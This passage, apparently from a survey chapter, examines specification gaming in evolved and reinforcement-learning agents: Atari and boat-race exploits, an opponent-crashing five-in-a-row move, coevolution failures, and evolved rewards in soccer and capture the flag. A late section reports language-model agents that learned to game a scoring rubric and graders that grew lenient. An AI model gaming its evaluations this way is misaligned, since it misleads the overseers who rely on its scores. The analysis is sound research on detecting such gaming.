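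Other researchers who use Atari games have removed exploits that hindered their agents. Two examples come from Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, and involve search methods other than evolution. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) used uncertainty-guided tree search, which found an undocumented bug that let the player collect the same key repeatedly. This trapped the player on one level, so the researchers added a detector that compares part of the screen with stored images of the room where the bug occurs. In *First return, then explore* (2020), the player learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards because dying carried no penalty. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, where a bug in the emulated game blocked the way to the next level, so the researchers ended those games at the first death.

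Faulty scoring can also make a good player look bad. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes a player trained by reinforcement learning that played the game Asterix almost perfectly. Whenever its score reached a million, the emulator sent a reward of minus a million and the total went back to zero. A weaker player could therefore get a higher reported score. Few people would call this hacking, but it makes score comparisons just as unreliable.

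### Exploits that need no bug

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, a player trained by reinforcement learning found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

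The boat game's software worked as designed, but its targets gave points again each time they reappeared, like the flag that a player could drop and pick up for 0.1 points a time. Krakovna and colleagues therefore class the targets as a shaping reward that changed which behaviour was best. The boat's score was also much less suspicious than the Q\*bert record. It was 20% above human players' scores, about what a designer might hope for from a good racer, while a total forty times the old record makes people look for an explanation. OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback on the boat's play might have prevented the circling.

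Reinforcement learning has produced similar behaviour in other games. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that agents playing Road Runner learn to die at a precise moment to repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the harder second level. The researchers trained a separate network to block such deaths, but warned that an agent might by chance find deaths that looked different enough to get past it. In the dungeon game NetHack, players earn points by killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that raised this score but neglected Ascension, the achievement that the score was meant to encourage.

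Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a case in which an agent was scored directly on winning. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could specify very large coordinates for its moves. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away, which won many games. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

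Counting wins is the obvious alternative to a shaped reward, but this player exploited it. Held-out opponents might not have helped, because any that stored the board in the same way would also have crashed, giving the network an excellent held-out win rate. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares could have kept playing and shown how good the network was. Whether the network cheated is debatable. Lehman and colleagues call such moves non-existent, although an infinite board does seem to contain those squares.

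The collection also covers NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots. Its developers expected the robots to learn to walk around walls, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. A little-known bug in the game engine made this possible, and after the team fixed it, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

### What a collection of anecdotes can count

These stories show that selection can find exploits that experienced designers missed, and often show how, but they can't be used to estimate how frequently it happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for the field, received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The 90 might come from a few hundred projects or many thousands, and people don't submit anecdotes about evolution working as intended. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how common such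 surprises are, but they still conclude from the diversity and abundance of their examples that surprise is common. That is plausible, but the collection isn't enough to support it. Their category of surprise is also broader than hacking, since it includes legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected.

Some selection effects instead make exploits look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so many exploits never appear in print. An exploit that raises the score only slightly may go unnoticed. The published stories could therefore overstate or understate the true frequency, and collecting more of them in the same way would not settle which. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list to which anyone can submit cases, has the same limitation. Submissions must show behaviour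 that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution, so the Seaquest submarine would not qualify, and the number of failures like it remains unknown.

The Atari experiment allows at least a rough estimate of how often training produces a network that exploits a bug. The table above covers 24 training runs, and at least one of the final networks did so. One case in 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the runs covered only eight games. The researchers also had a very high score to draw their attention to the bug. They might not have noticed a network that gained a few hundred points from a minor bug in Beam Rider.

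## The numbers game and pursuit contests: when fitness is only relative

In coevolution, a player's fitness depends on opponents or partners that are also evolving. A player that wins half its games may be a beginner or an expert, depending on the skill of its opponents. By contrast, scoring 5,000 points in an Atari game is the same achievement in generation 500 as in generation 1, even if it is weak evidence of good play.

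Designers tolerate this because coevolution eases the bootstrap problem. Beginners face other beginners, so some of them win, and the opposition gets harder as the players improve. Selection can also use wins directly, without a shaped reward. But every win for one side is a loss for the other, so without draws the two sides' win rates always average 50%, and neither rate changes if both sides improve at the same pace.

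This is the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 for the hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

### Players that are only numbers

In 2001 Watson and Pollack built the numbers game, in which each player is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Two populations evolve by playing against each other. Because a player's number is its quality, experimenters know exactly how good every player is, which designers of soccer or chess players do not.

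Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, defines the two quantities that matter here. Objective fitness depends on the player alone, and in this game it is simply the number x. Subjective fitness is the share of games a player wins against a random sample of μ opponents, s₁ to s_μ, from the other population:

$$f_{sub}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}\operatorname{score}(x,s_i), \qquad \operatorname{score}(x,s_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > s_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

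Selection uses subjective fitness, so that is the proxy, and objective fitness is the true objective.

Suppose population A consists of the numbers 40, 42, 45 and 48, population B consists of 38, 41, 44 and 47, and everyone plays everyone on the other side. The 45 beats 38, 41 and 44 but loses to 47, so its subjective fitness is 0.75. The 40 beats only the 38 and gets 0.25. Population A as a whole wins 62.5% of its games. The lower rows are two things that might have happened some generations later:

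| Situation | Population A | Population B | A's average number | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 42, 45, 48 | 38, 41, 44, 47 | 43.75 | 62.5% |
| Both gain 30 | 70, 72, 75, 78 | 68, 71, 74, 77 | 73.75 | 62.5% |
| A loses 5, B loses 20 | 35, 37, 40, 43 | 18, 21, 24, 27 | 38.75 | 100% |

When both populations gain 30, the win rate does not change. When both decline, A's win rate rises to 100% because B's players get worse faster. Selection would not cause that decline, since a higher number never does worse than a lower one against the same opponents. Mutation could, if selection is too weak to offset it.

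### Losing contact, specialising and circling

*Co-evolutionary Design II*, a university lecture by Noble, summarises Watson and Pollack's findings. With 25 players in each population and 15 opponents per player, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each player met only one opponent, the populations periodically disengaged. In a disengaged state, one side wins practically every game, so the players within each population all get the same score and selection has no differences to act on. The last row of the table shows such a state, with everyone in A scoring 1 and everyone in B scoring 0.

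A larger sample probably helps because it is more likely to include a rare win. Suppose the best players on the trailing side can beat one opponent in ten. In a single game, such a player has a 10% chance of winning and so of standing out from teammates that always lose. Over fifteen games against randomly drawn opponents, the chance of at least one win is 79%.

Another remedy is to reward opponents for being informative instead of unbeatable. Noble describes work by Cartlidge on sorting networks, which put lists of numbers in order. The networks coevolve with "parasites", which are lists that are hard to sort. Cartlidge changed the parasites' fitness so that it no longer simply rose with the share of networks they defeated, and in simulations this helped against disengagement.

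Narrow specialisation appears once players have more than one skill. In another version of the game, each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player who is higher on the number where the two differ most. The objective is still to be high on all ten. A player with ten 6s, totalling 60, loses to a player with one 10 and nine 3s, totalling 37, because the largest difference is the 4 points between 10 and 6. Populations under this rule improved a few numbers at a time and never produced true generalists. Mutation can lower any number that decides no contests without affecting the player's results.

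If the contest turns instead on the number where the two players are closest, strategies can become intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A. Noble points out that this rule can drive true quality down, and that the fall is not random drift. An invented line of champions with two numbers each shows how:

| Champion | Numbers | True quality (sum) | Against the previous champion | Against the first champion |
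|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 7 | 13 | – | – |
| 2 | 3 and 8 | 11 | wins | wins |
| 3 | 4 and 6 | 10 | wins | loses |
| 4 | 1 and 8 | 9 | wins | wins |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 7 | wins | loses |

Champion 2 beats champion 1 because their second numbers are closer together than their first numbers, and champion 2's second number is higher (8 against 7). Every champion beats the one before it, yet quality falls by almost half. A designer who compared each new champion only with its predecessor would see a win in each of the five generations.

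### Games against ancestors

The last column of that table is a basic version of a test that Cliff and Miller proposed in 1995. They were studying simulated pursuers and evaders that coevolved, and they could not tell from fitness curves whether the two sides were progressing, cycling or drifting. So they saved the best player of every generation and, after the run, had it play the best opponents from all earlier generations. They called this "current individual against ancestral opponents", or CIAO.

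The results form a triangular grid with a dot for each win. If pursuers improve steadily, the pursuer from generation 300 catches the evaders from generations 1 to 299, and its row is full. Gaps in the row mean that the pursuers either lost the ability to catch those evaders or never had it.

Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes the master tournament, an extension by Nolfi and Floreano that adds games against opponents from later generations. The games then fill a whole square, so N generations require N² games. Miconi and Channon spent 500 generations evolving simulated creatures that fight over a cube. A full tournament would have required 250,000 games, so they sampled about every tenth generation and played 2,500.

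In one run, the champion from about generation 310 could beat opponents from around generations 410 to 430. Only one other champion sampled from its population could do so, from about generation 460. The population had evidently found a way to beat those opponents about a hundred generations before they existed, lost it, and found it again only after their generations had passed. The win rate during the run could not have shown this, because the creatures from generation 310 never met those opponents.

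Such losses are typical of pursuit contests. Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe the most common outcome as a limit cycle, in which players repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies.

### The hall of fame

An obvious cure for forgetting is to keep testing players on old opponents. In Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, from 1997, a copy of each generation's best player goes into an archive, and new players earn their fitness against opponents drawn from it. A player that can no longer beat an early strategy pays for it. (Evolved Core War programs also face past champions, and a maritime capture-the-flag project adds champions to its opponent pool.)

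Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey in two experiments. Each generation faced only the latest opposing champion in the first, and also faced the earlier champions, called a hall of fame, in the second. Miconi and Channon report that the hall of fame produced a sturdier arms race, in which later players were clearly better at outperforming their own ancestors. But in some circumstances those players lost to players that had evolved without a hall of fame.

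One likely reason is that the archive fills up with outdated opponents. After 500 generations, on average only one of ten randomly drawn opponents comes from the latest 50. All ten also come from the same evolutionary line, so a player can do well by learning that line's habits. Randomly generated opponents would avoid this, but they never get stronger, and players that train on them remain weak.

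The hall of fame also weakens the ancestor test because it makes results against long-gone opponents part of the fitness score. In plain coevolution, those results are a held-out measure.

### Which progress a test can detect

Miconi's answer to this confusion, published in 2009, was to separate three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against those of earlier generations, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents. A designer who wants a player that can beat anyone wants global progress. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, match each kind with tests:

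| Test | Opponents | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate during training | Whoever is evolving at the time | None of the three on its own |
| Old and new players against the same recent opponents | The last few generations | Local progress |
| Ancestor test | All earlier generations of the same run | Local and historical progress |
| Master tournament | Earlier and later generations of the same run | Historical progress, with some indication of global |
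| Cross-test | Champions from separate runs | An estimate of global progress |

The win rate can't measure even local progress because the opponents change along with the player. A cross-test against champions from separate runs is the best of these measures, but it is still only an estimate. Runs of the same algorithm on the same task may all miss the same strategy, and then none of their champions can reveal the gap.

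### Four ways to choose opponents

Simione and Nolfi wrote in 2019 that competitive coevolution had not yet shown evidence of long-term global progress, but Nolfi and Pagliuca found some in a later comparison. In their experiments, two simulated wheeled robots share a walled 3-by-3-metre arena for up to 1,000 time steps. The predator scores more the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's. The prey's wheels can turn slightly faster than the predator's, to keep the contest balanced.

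Every method in the comparison mutates the robots' neural networks with the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, and scores each variant against ten opponents. The methods differ in how they choose those opponents:

- Archive is the hall of fame, with ten opponents drawn at random from all past champions.
- Maxsolve* limits the archive to 25,000 robots. It discards robots that never do better than some other archived robot against opponents from any phase of the run.
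- Archive* has ten populations on each side contribute to one shared archive, which makes the opponents more varied.
- Generalist keeps no archive, only 80 robots on each side. Copies of ten of them train for 20 generations against ten strong opponents and then face all 80. A copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it outperforms it.

Each method had ten runs of 75 billion time steps. The champions from all 40 runs then played each other, with these average scores:

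| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist's lead over every other method is statistically significant for both predators and prey, as is Archive*'s lead over Archive. The paper's conclusion also ranks Archive* above Maxsolve*, but the direct tests give p-values of 0.112 for predators and 0.044 for prey, both above the paper's significance threshold of 0.0167.

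All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so without setbacks, probably because of its second round of testing. A copy that has only learned to exploit its ten training opponents gains little against the other 70. Because those 70 are also part of selection, the evidence that Generalist works comes from the champions of other runs.

The comparison covers only one task and leaves out plain coevolution without an archive, so it cannot show how much any of the methods improved on that baseline. An agent with a high average score can also still have a glaring weakness, because losing completely to one opponent out of forty lowers the average by at most 0.025. One of the Generalist predators, for example, is effective against most prey but spins on the spot when a particular prey champion moves back and forth.

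### When the evaluator evolves too

In 2026 several groups extended coevolution to the evaluator. Their systems improve language-model agents that write code, scientific papers or proofs rather than play games, often where no automatic score exists and another agent has to grade the work. *DUET* (2026), for instance, alternates between improving the instructions and skills of a solver and those of its grader. These systems carry the same risk as the numbers game, because grades can rise while the work gets worse if the grader becomes more lenient.

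*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) limits this risk by dividing the search into epochs. Within each epoch, one unchanging evaluator grades all the agents. Meanwhile, challengers to the evaluator evolve, and the system scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as proofs graded by human experts. A challenger replaces the current evaluator at the end of the epoch only if it beats it on the anchor. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are not comparable with the new one's.

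Iacob and colleagues also bound the loss from a bad replacement. If every measured anchor score is within η of the exact one, the new evaluator's exact score can be at most 2η below the old one's. With an error of 2 percentage points, each replacement can lose at most 4 points, although several such losses could add up. Anchor scores determine which evaluator survives, so the anchor is part of selection and not a held-out test. For final testing, they reserve data that the search never uses.

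The clearest gain was in coding, where such a test exists. The best agent from a search with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out programming tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation. The benchmark's own tests also guided both searches.

The results for proofs are weaker. The best coevolved proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. But one of those graders had evolved in the same search. The lead disappears without that grader, with the coevolved writer averaging 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

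An anchor also covers only the mistakes that its examples can reveal. In the paper-writing experiment, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known verdicts. With equal search effort, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the coevolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer that evolved under a fixed reviewer. No human reviewed the papers, so it is unknown whether the coevolved writer's were better.

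In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a metric built from small detectors, each of which checks for a particular fault. The metric evolves to agree with one anchor, a set of ten reference items, and an audit then compares it with a second anchor to which it has no access. When the researchers removed the anchor safeguards, the metric degenerated into an uninformative detector.

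Even with the safeguards, agents that wrote reports learned to game the scoring rubric. An independent judge detected the gaming, and adding one detector fixed the metric. A judge that knew the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs it decided.

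## Soccer and team games: letting match results correct the shaped reward

Players can exploit shaped rewards, and wins are rare early in training, so several groups working on team games have used both shaped rewards and match results. Players learn from the shaped reward, and match results determine which players are copied.

This suits population-based training (PBT), in which each player can learn from an internal reward of its own that evolution adjusts between rounds of learning. Jaderberg and colleagues, who trained the capture-the-flag players in Quake III, write the two aims like this (slightly simplified):

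$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,w(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the player's team wins})$$

Here ρₜ is an event in the game, such as picking up a flag, and w gives the number of points this particular player receives for it. Reinforcement learning increases the inner quantity while w stays fixed, and evolution changes w and keeps the changes associated with winning.

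Selecting on the internal reward would make no sense in this design, because every player has its own reward weights w. A mutation that doubled all of a player's weights would double its total reward without improving its play. Selecting on wins also deals with the flag-dropping trick, because a player that used it would collect plenty of internal reward but lose matches, and a better player's network and weights would probably replace its own.

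### Two-a-side soccer

Liu and colleagues built a soccer simulation in which each player is a sphere with two arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump. Two teams of two play for up to 45 seconds or until somebody scores. The internal reward has four channels:

- a reward for scoring a goal
- a penalty for conceding one
- a reward for moving towards the ball
- a reward for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal

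None of these pays for passing. Each channel j has its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, so a player tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\alpha_j\sum_{t}\gamma_j^{\,t}\,r_j(t)\right]$$

The separate discounts let a player plan far ahead for goals but only a short time ahead for reaching the ball. Players act 20 times a second, so a goal ten seconds away counts for 13% of its value with a discount of 0.99 and 82% with a discount of 0.999.

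The population has 32 players, and evolution works on them as follows:

1. Four players drawn at random play a match, and the result changes their Elo ratings, the system that chess uses.
2. When a player has trained for long enough since its last comparison, the algorithm compares it with another player chosen at random. If the ratings give it less than a 47% chance of winning, it copies the other player's network.
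3. For each setting, including the reward weights and discounts, a coin flip decides whether it takes the other player's value or keeps its own.
4. Each setting then has a 10% chance of a mutation, which changes it by a factor of about 20%.

The ratings prevent a few lucky goals from deciding who copies whom. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the expected result for i is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

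and after a match i's rating changes by 0.1 times the difference between the actual and the expected result. A 47% chance corresponds to a gap of about 21 points. In one-against-one play, a player would have to beat an equally rated opponent more than 200 times in a row to open up a gap that large.

Early in training, players ran at the ball at full speed and teammates crowded around it. The weight on approaching the ball then fell quickly compared with the others, and its discount factor shifted towards short-term reward. The discount factors for scoring goals and moving the ball upfield rose, so players looked further ahead. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero at first and grew again near the end, which suggests that players learned to score before they learned to defend.

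Teammates also spread out again, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. Liu and colleagues set up a test in which a player has the ball, with two opponents in front of them and a teammate on one side or the other, and ran 100 episodes for each side. After 5 billion training steps, the players completed 0 passes with the teammate on one side and 31 on the other, with 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56 passes, with 24 and 27 interceptions.

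So cooperation can develop without a reward for it. It is less clear how much of this came from evolving the weights. A player that copies a strong network also copies about half of its settings, so a useless weight can spread along with good play. Liu and colleagues tested evolution with and without shaping, but they do not report an important comparison, shaping with fixed weights. Players trained that way might also have stopped chasing the ball once they could score, since the goal reward was part of the learning from the start.

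A follow-up paper, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), gave the players humanoid bodies with 56 controllable joint movements. Random play is hopeless with such a body, so training had three stages. Players imitated recorded human movements, then practised skills such as dribbling and shooting in separate drills, and only then played two-a-side matches. PBT ran during the drills and the matches. The drills serve part of the purpose of a shaped reward before the first match.

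### Evolved rewards in capture the flag

The capture-the-flag experiments include the comparison that the soccer experiments lack. Jaderberg and colleagues used Quake III's own points scheme as the fixed shaped reward. It gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate does, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag (which sends the opponent back to base), and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging anyone else. It subtracts nothing when the other team captures a flag.

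In the evolving version, each of 30 players started with random weights on 13 kinds of event, with sizes between 0.1 and 10. The researchers fixed the signs in advance, so capturing a flag was always good and being tagged was always bad. Mutations raised or lowered a weight by 20%, so evolution could change how much an event mattered but not whether it was a reward or a penalty. If the researchers had misjudged a sign, evolution could at best have shrunk that weight.

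PBT compared two players by using their ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. This estimate measures winning as a team, so it gives no advantage to a player that collects points at its teammate's expense.

One test removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of a player could fetch in a match. No version in this table had trained on that exercise:

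| Player | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Quake's scripted bots | 14 |
| Trained against copies of itself, fixed points | 9 |
| PBT, fixed points | 14 |
| PBT, evolved rewards | 23 |
| PBT, evolved rewards and a network with two timescales | 37 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward, so evolving it raised the number of flags fetched by about 64%. Selection never used this exercise, so it serves as a held-out test, although fetching flags from an undefended base is only part of winning. In rated matches with opponents, the full design also played well above the level of strong human players, which the hand-shaped baseline never did.

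As in soccer, the weights moved from attack towards defence. The reward for picking up the flag started large and then shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for their captures doubled. Players also spent more time defending their base. A changing reward may suit a game in which everybody keeps improving. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when all agents evolve together, the best internal reward for each keeps changing, so evolution has no fixed reward to converge on. But the ablation cannot show that the changes themselves helped, because Quake's points may have been a poor choice of reward, and nobody reports training a new population with the final evolved weights held constant.

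### Keeping the two rewards apart

PBT still adds all the rewards into one sum for each learner. Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, never combine the team's reward with those of its members. Their method, MERL, runs two processes side by side:

1. Ten teams play, and each team's fitness is the team reward. The four best teams survive unchanged, and selection, crossover and mutation fill the other places.
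2. A separate team learns by a gradient method, with each player pursuing only its own reward. It learns from its own games and from recordings of the evolving teams' games.
3. At regular intervals, a copy of the gradient-trained team replaces the weakest team in the population. From then on it competes on the team reward like every other team.

Khadka and colleagues illustrate the idea with two rovers that have to observe two sites, A and B. Rover 1 is closer to B but has enough fuel to reach either, while rover 2 can only reach B. Each rover's own reward rises as it gets closer to its nearest site, so both drive to B and nobody observes A.

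A gradient learner trained only on the team reward learned nothing, because it almost never received that reward. A gradient learner trained on a mixture of both rewards learned to drive, but sent rover 1 to B. Plain evolution also settled on this greedy solution, even though it selected on the team reward, because random mutation was far more likely to produce it than the right one. MERL found the right solution because its gradient learner supplied rovers that could drive to a site, so evolution only had to choose between sites.

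In their main experiments, Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with plain evolution and two gradient methods for teams, MADDPG and a more stable variant, MATD3, on four kinds of task. In each generation they picked the fittest team and scored it on ten fresh games, so that luck in the games used for selection would not inflate its score.

| Task | What the team reward measures | MERL compared with plain evolution | Gradient-trained teams in the population |
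|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | Touches of a faster prey that also learns | Ahead, and much faster to learn | Survived more often than chance throughout |
| Physical deception | Getting near a target while keeping an opponent away from it | Same level, reached sooner | Helped early, less later |
| Keep-Away | Getting near a target that an opponent guards | Slightly behind | Selection discarded almost all of them |
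| Rover exploration | Share of sites observed | Far ahead | Helped early, less later |

Rover exploration was the hardest test because several rovers, up to seven, had to reach a site together for it to count. Every method except MERL deteriorated quickly once a site needed more than three. In one example where sites needed three rovers, a team trained by MERL split into two groups of three and observed three of the four sites. A team trained by MADDPG on mixed rewards observed none, although its rovers could navigate to sites. Khadka and colleagues also tried several fixed weights for the team reward in MATD3's mixture, and none worked.

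That is good evidence against a fixed mixture on this task. It is weaker evidence about a mixture that evolves, because PBT was not among the methods tested. The Keep-Away result also limits this evidence, because the gradient-trained teams were useless there even though the team reward was just the sum of the players' own rewards, so the two did not conflict. Both gradient methods also did badly against the guard, which kept learning. Selection protected the population from these bad teams, but each still took up a place and some computing time.

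### Credit for one player's part

A team result has a further weakness as a fitness score, since it gives the same credit to everyone on the team. A bad player with good teammates can become a parent, while a good player with bad teammates may not. Colby and Tumer address this with the difference evaluation, which compares the team's score with the score it would have had without the player. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, define it as

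$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}+c_i)$$

G is the team score, z is everything that happened, z₋ᵢ is the part that player i did not affect, and cᵢ is a fixed replacement for the player. If the replacement is empty, the formula removes the player.

Suppose two players search a castle. The hall holds a treasure worth 10 points and the cellar holds one worth 6, and the team can collect each treasure once. Player 1 always goes to the hall. A local reward would pay player 2 for the treasure in the room it enters, whether or not player 1 is there too:

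| Player 2 goes to | Team score | Player 2's local reward | Player 2's difference credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| The cellar | 16 | 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

Player 2 gets a higher local reward in the hall, where it adds nothing to the team score. If it moves to the cellar, its difference credit and the team score both rise by 6.

This always happens when the other players' behaviour is fixed. The score without player i does not depend on what player i does, so it cancels when player i switches from action a to action a′:

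$$D_i(a') - D_i(a) = G(a',\text{others}) - G(a,\text{others})$$

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of players for a similar reason. But the equation also means that difference credit ranks candidates with the same teammates exactly as the team score does. It is more useful when candidates have different teammates. Suppose candidate X finds the cellar treasure while its teammate finds nothing, and candidate Y follows its teammate into the hall. X's team scores 6 and Y's scores 10, so selection on the team score favors Y. X's difference credit is 6 and Y's is 0, so selection on difference credit favors X.

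The guarantee covers only one change at a time. If both players start in the hall, either would earn 6 by moving to the cellar while the other stays. If both move, the team score drops from 10 to 6.

Colby and Tumer tested the idea on teams of 10 to 100 agents, evolving a separate population for each position on the team. In one task, rovers observe sites, and only the closest observation of each site counts. A rover's credit is the value of its observation minus the value of the next closest rover's, so a rover that is never the closest to a site earns nothing. In another task, agents have to spread out across a plane. Removing an agent gives the others more room, so simple removal is a poor measure of its contribution. Colby and Tumer instead replaced the agent with a default one at a fixed distance. The formula they print for this task leaves out the subtraction, so the rover task is the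 cleaner test.

Difference credit improved the team score by up to 50% compared with giving every agent the team's score. The gain rose to as much as 75% when half of each agent's fitness came from its contribution to the best team found so far, which works like a hall of fame of teammates instead of opponents. Selection therefore became better at raising G, but these gains are not evidence that G was the right score. If G counted flag grabs instead of wins, difference credit would accurately reward each player for its grabs.

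Removal also fails when a task needs several players at once. If a site counts only when three rovers are there, and two have arrived, removing either one doesn't change the team's score, so both earn zero. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. One extra copy of either rover would complete the site, so both receive credit for getting there.

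Calculating a player's credit exactly requires a formula for the team score or a simulator that can replay the same moment without the player. Moghaddasi built such a simulator for wildfire crews trained by reinforcement learning, without evolution. The average burn score (lower is better) was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with replayed credit. Estimating the credit with a trained network worked no better than the shared reward. The networks predicted the team's total well, but their credit estimates for single actions were 9 to 42 times too large.

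Researchers now apply the same idea to teams of language models, as in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), but it does not always help. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), agents that each examine one region of an image pass their findings to another agent, which writes the report. Credit by removal gave slightly worse results than a shared reward. One suggested reason is that the writing agent normally receives findings from every region, so its score with one region removed partly measures how well it handles missing findings.

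### When winning is the wrong thing to select on

With all of these designs, the designer has to get the score used for selection right, instead of the shaped reward. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens if that score is wrong. In the game Cleanup, five players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player does best if the others do it. The researchers wanted the group to collect as many apples as possible.

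Each player had an evolving reward network, which could give it extra internal reward when the others did well or badly. When PBT selected these networks on each player's own return, with players matched at random, the group collected almost nothing, about as much as without the networks. Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected it on the group's total return. The players began to clean, and the group did about as well as with a reward that other researchers had designed by hand.

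The players learned in much the same way in both cases, and the evolved reward became useful only once selection matched the goal. However, the successful version changed two things, because the players also shared a network. Matching cooperative players with each other also worked, even with separate networks selected on individual returns, so changing the fitness score is not the only solution.

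Winning can also depend on skills the designer cares little about. The evolved capture-the-flag players hit the target with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted to a new opponent in about 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.56 for humans. A designer interested in teamwork would want to know how many of the wins came from quick, accurate shooting. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the players' accuracy to roughly human levels, the players still won more often than humans did. That result is reassuring about accuracy, but it took a separate experiment to get it, because the wins alone could not have shown it, just as the five-in-a-row network's wins did not show that its opponents were crashing.

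Ratings within a population, like all fitness in coevolution, are relative because they depend on which opponents a player beats. If every player crowds around the ball, none of them loses a match because of it. Selection can correct the habit only after some player finds a better one.

Liu and colleagues therefore measured progress against teams from outside the population. They took ten teams from earlier training schemes, had them play a million matches, and chose evaluators by Nash averaging. This method treats the choice of team as a game between two players and finds the mixture of teams that no single team can beat on average. Adding a copy of an existing team does not change the outcome, so including many similar teams cannot inflate a team's result. This left three teams, A, B and C. A won or drew 60% of its matches against B, B 71% against C, and C 65% against A. Elo ratings ranked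 B first and A fifth, which made B the favourite against A.

The new players' results depended on their opponents. In a tournament between the best teams from five training populations, the version with separate discounts had the highest rating. Against the three outside evaluators, it learned faster than the version with a single discount but finished with weaker results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training population was less diverse than the evaluators. They also suspect that players with memory overfitted to their own population, since players without memory did better in a similar design.

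*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for evolving language-model agents: a panel of opponents that is fixed at the start and kept out of selection. But a panel can expose only the weaknesses that its members exploit.

Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in two of their trained players by playing against them as a team on a single complicated map not used in training. The testers talked to each other as they played, drew maps and worked out which routes their opponents preferred. After six hours they were winning consistently by carrying flags along paths the trained players avoided. When every game had a new map, they won only 25% of games. Opponents could exploit the trained players' route habits only by studying one map over repeated games, and they had little reason to do that during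 training because the maps constantly changed.

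## Core War: programs that beat one opponent and lose to most others

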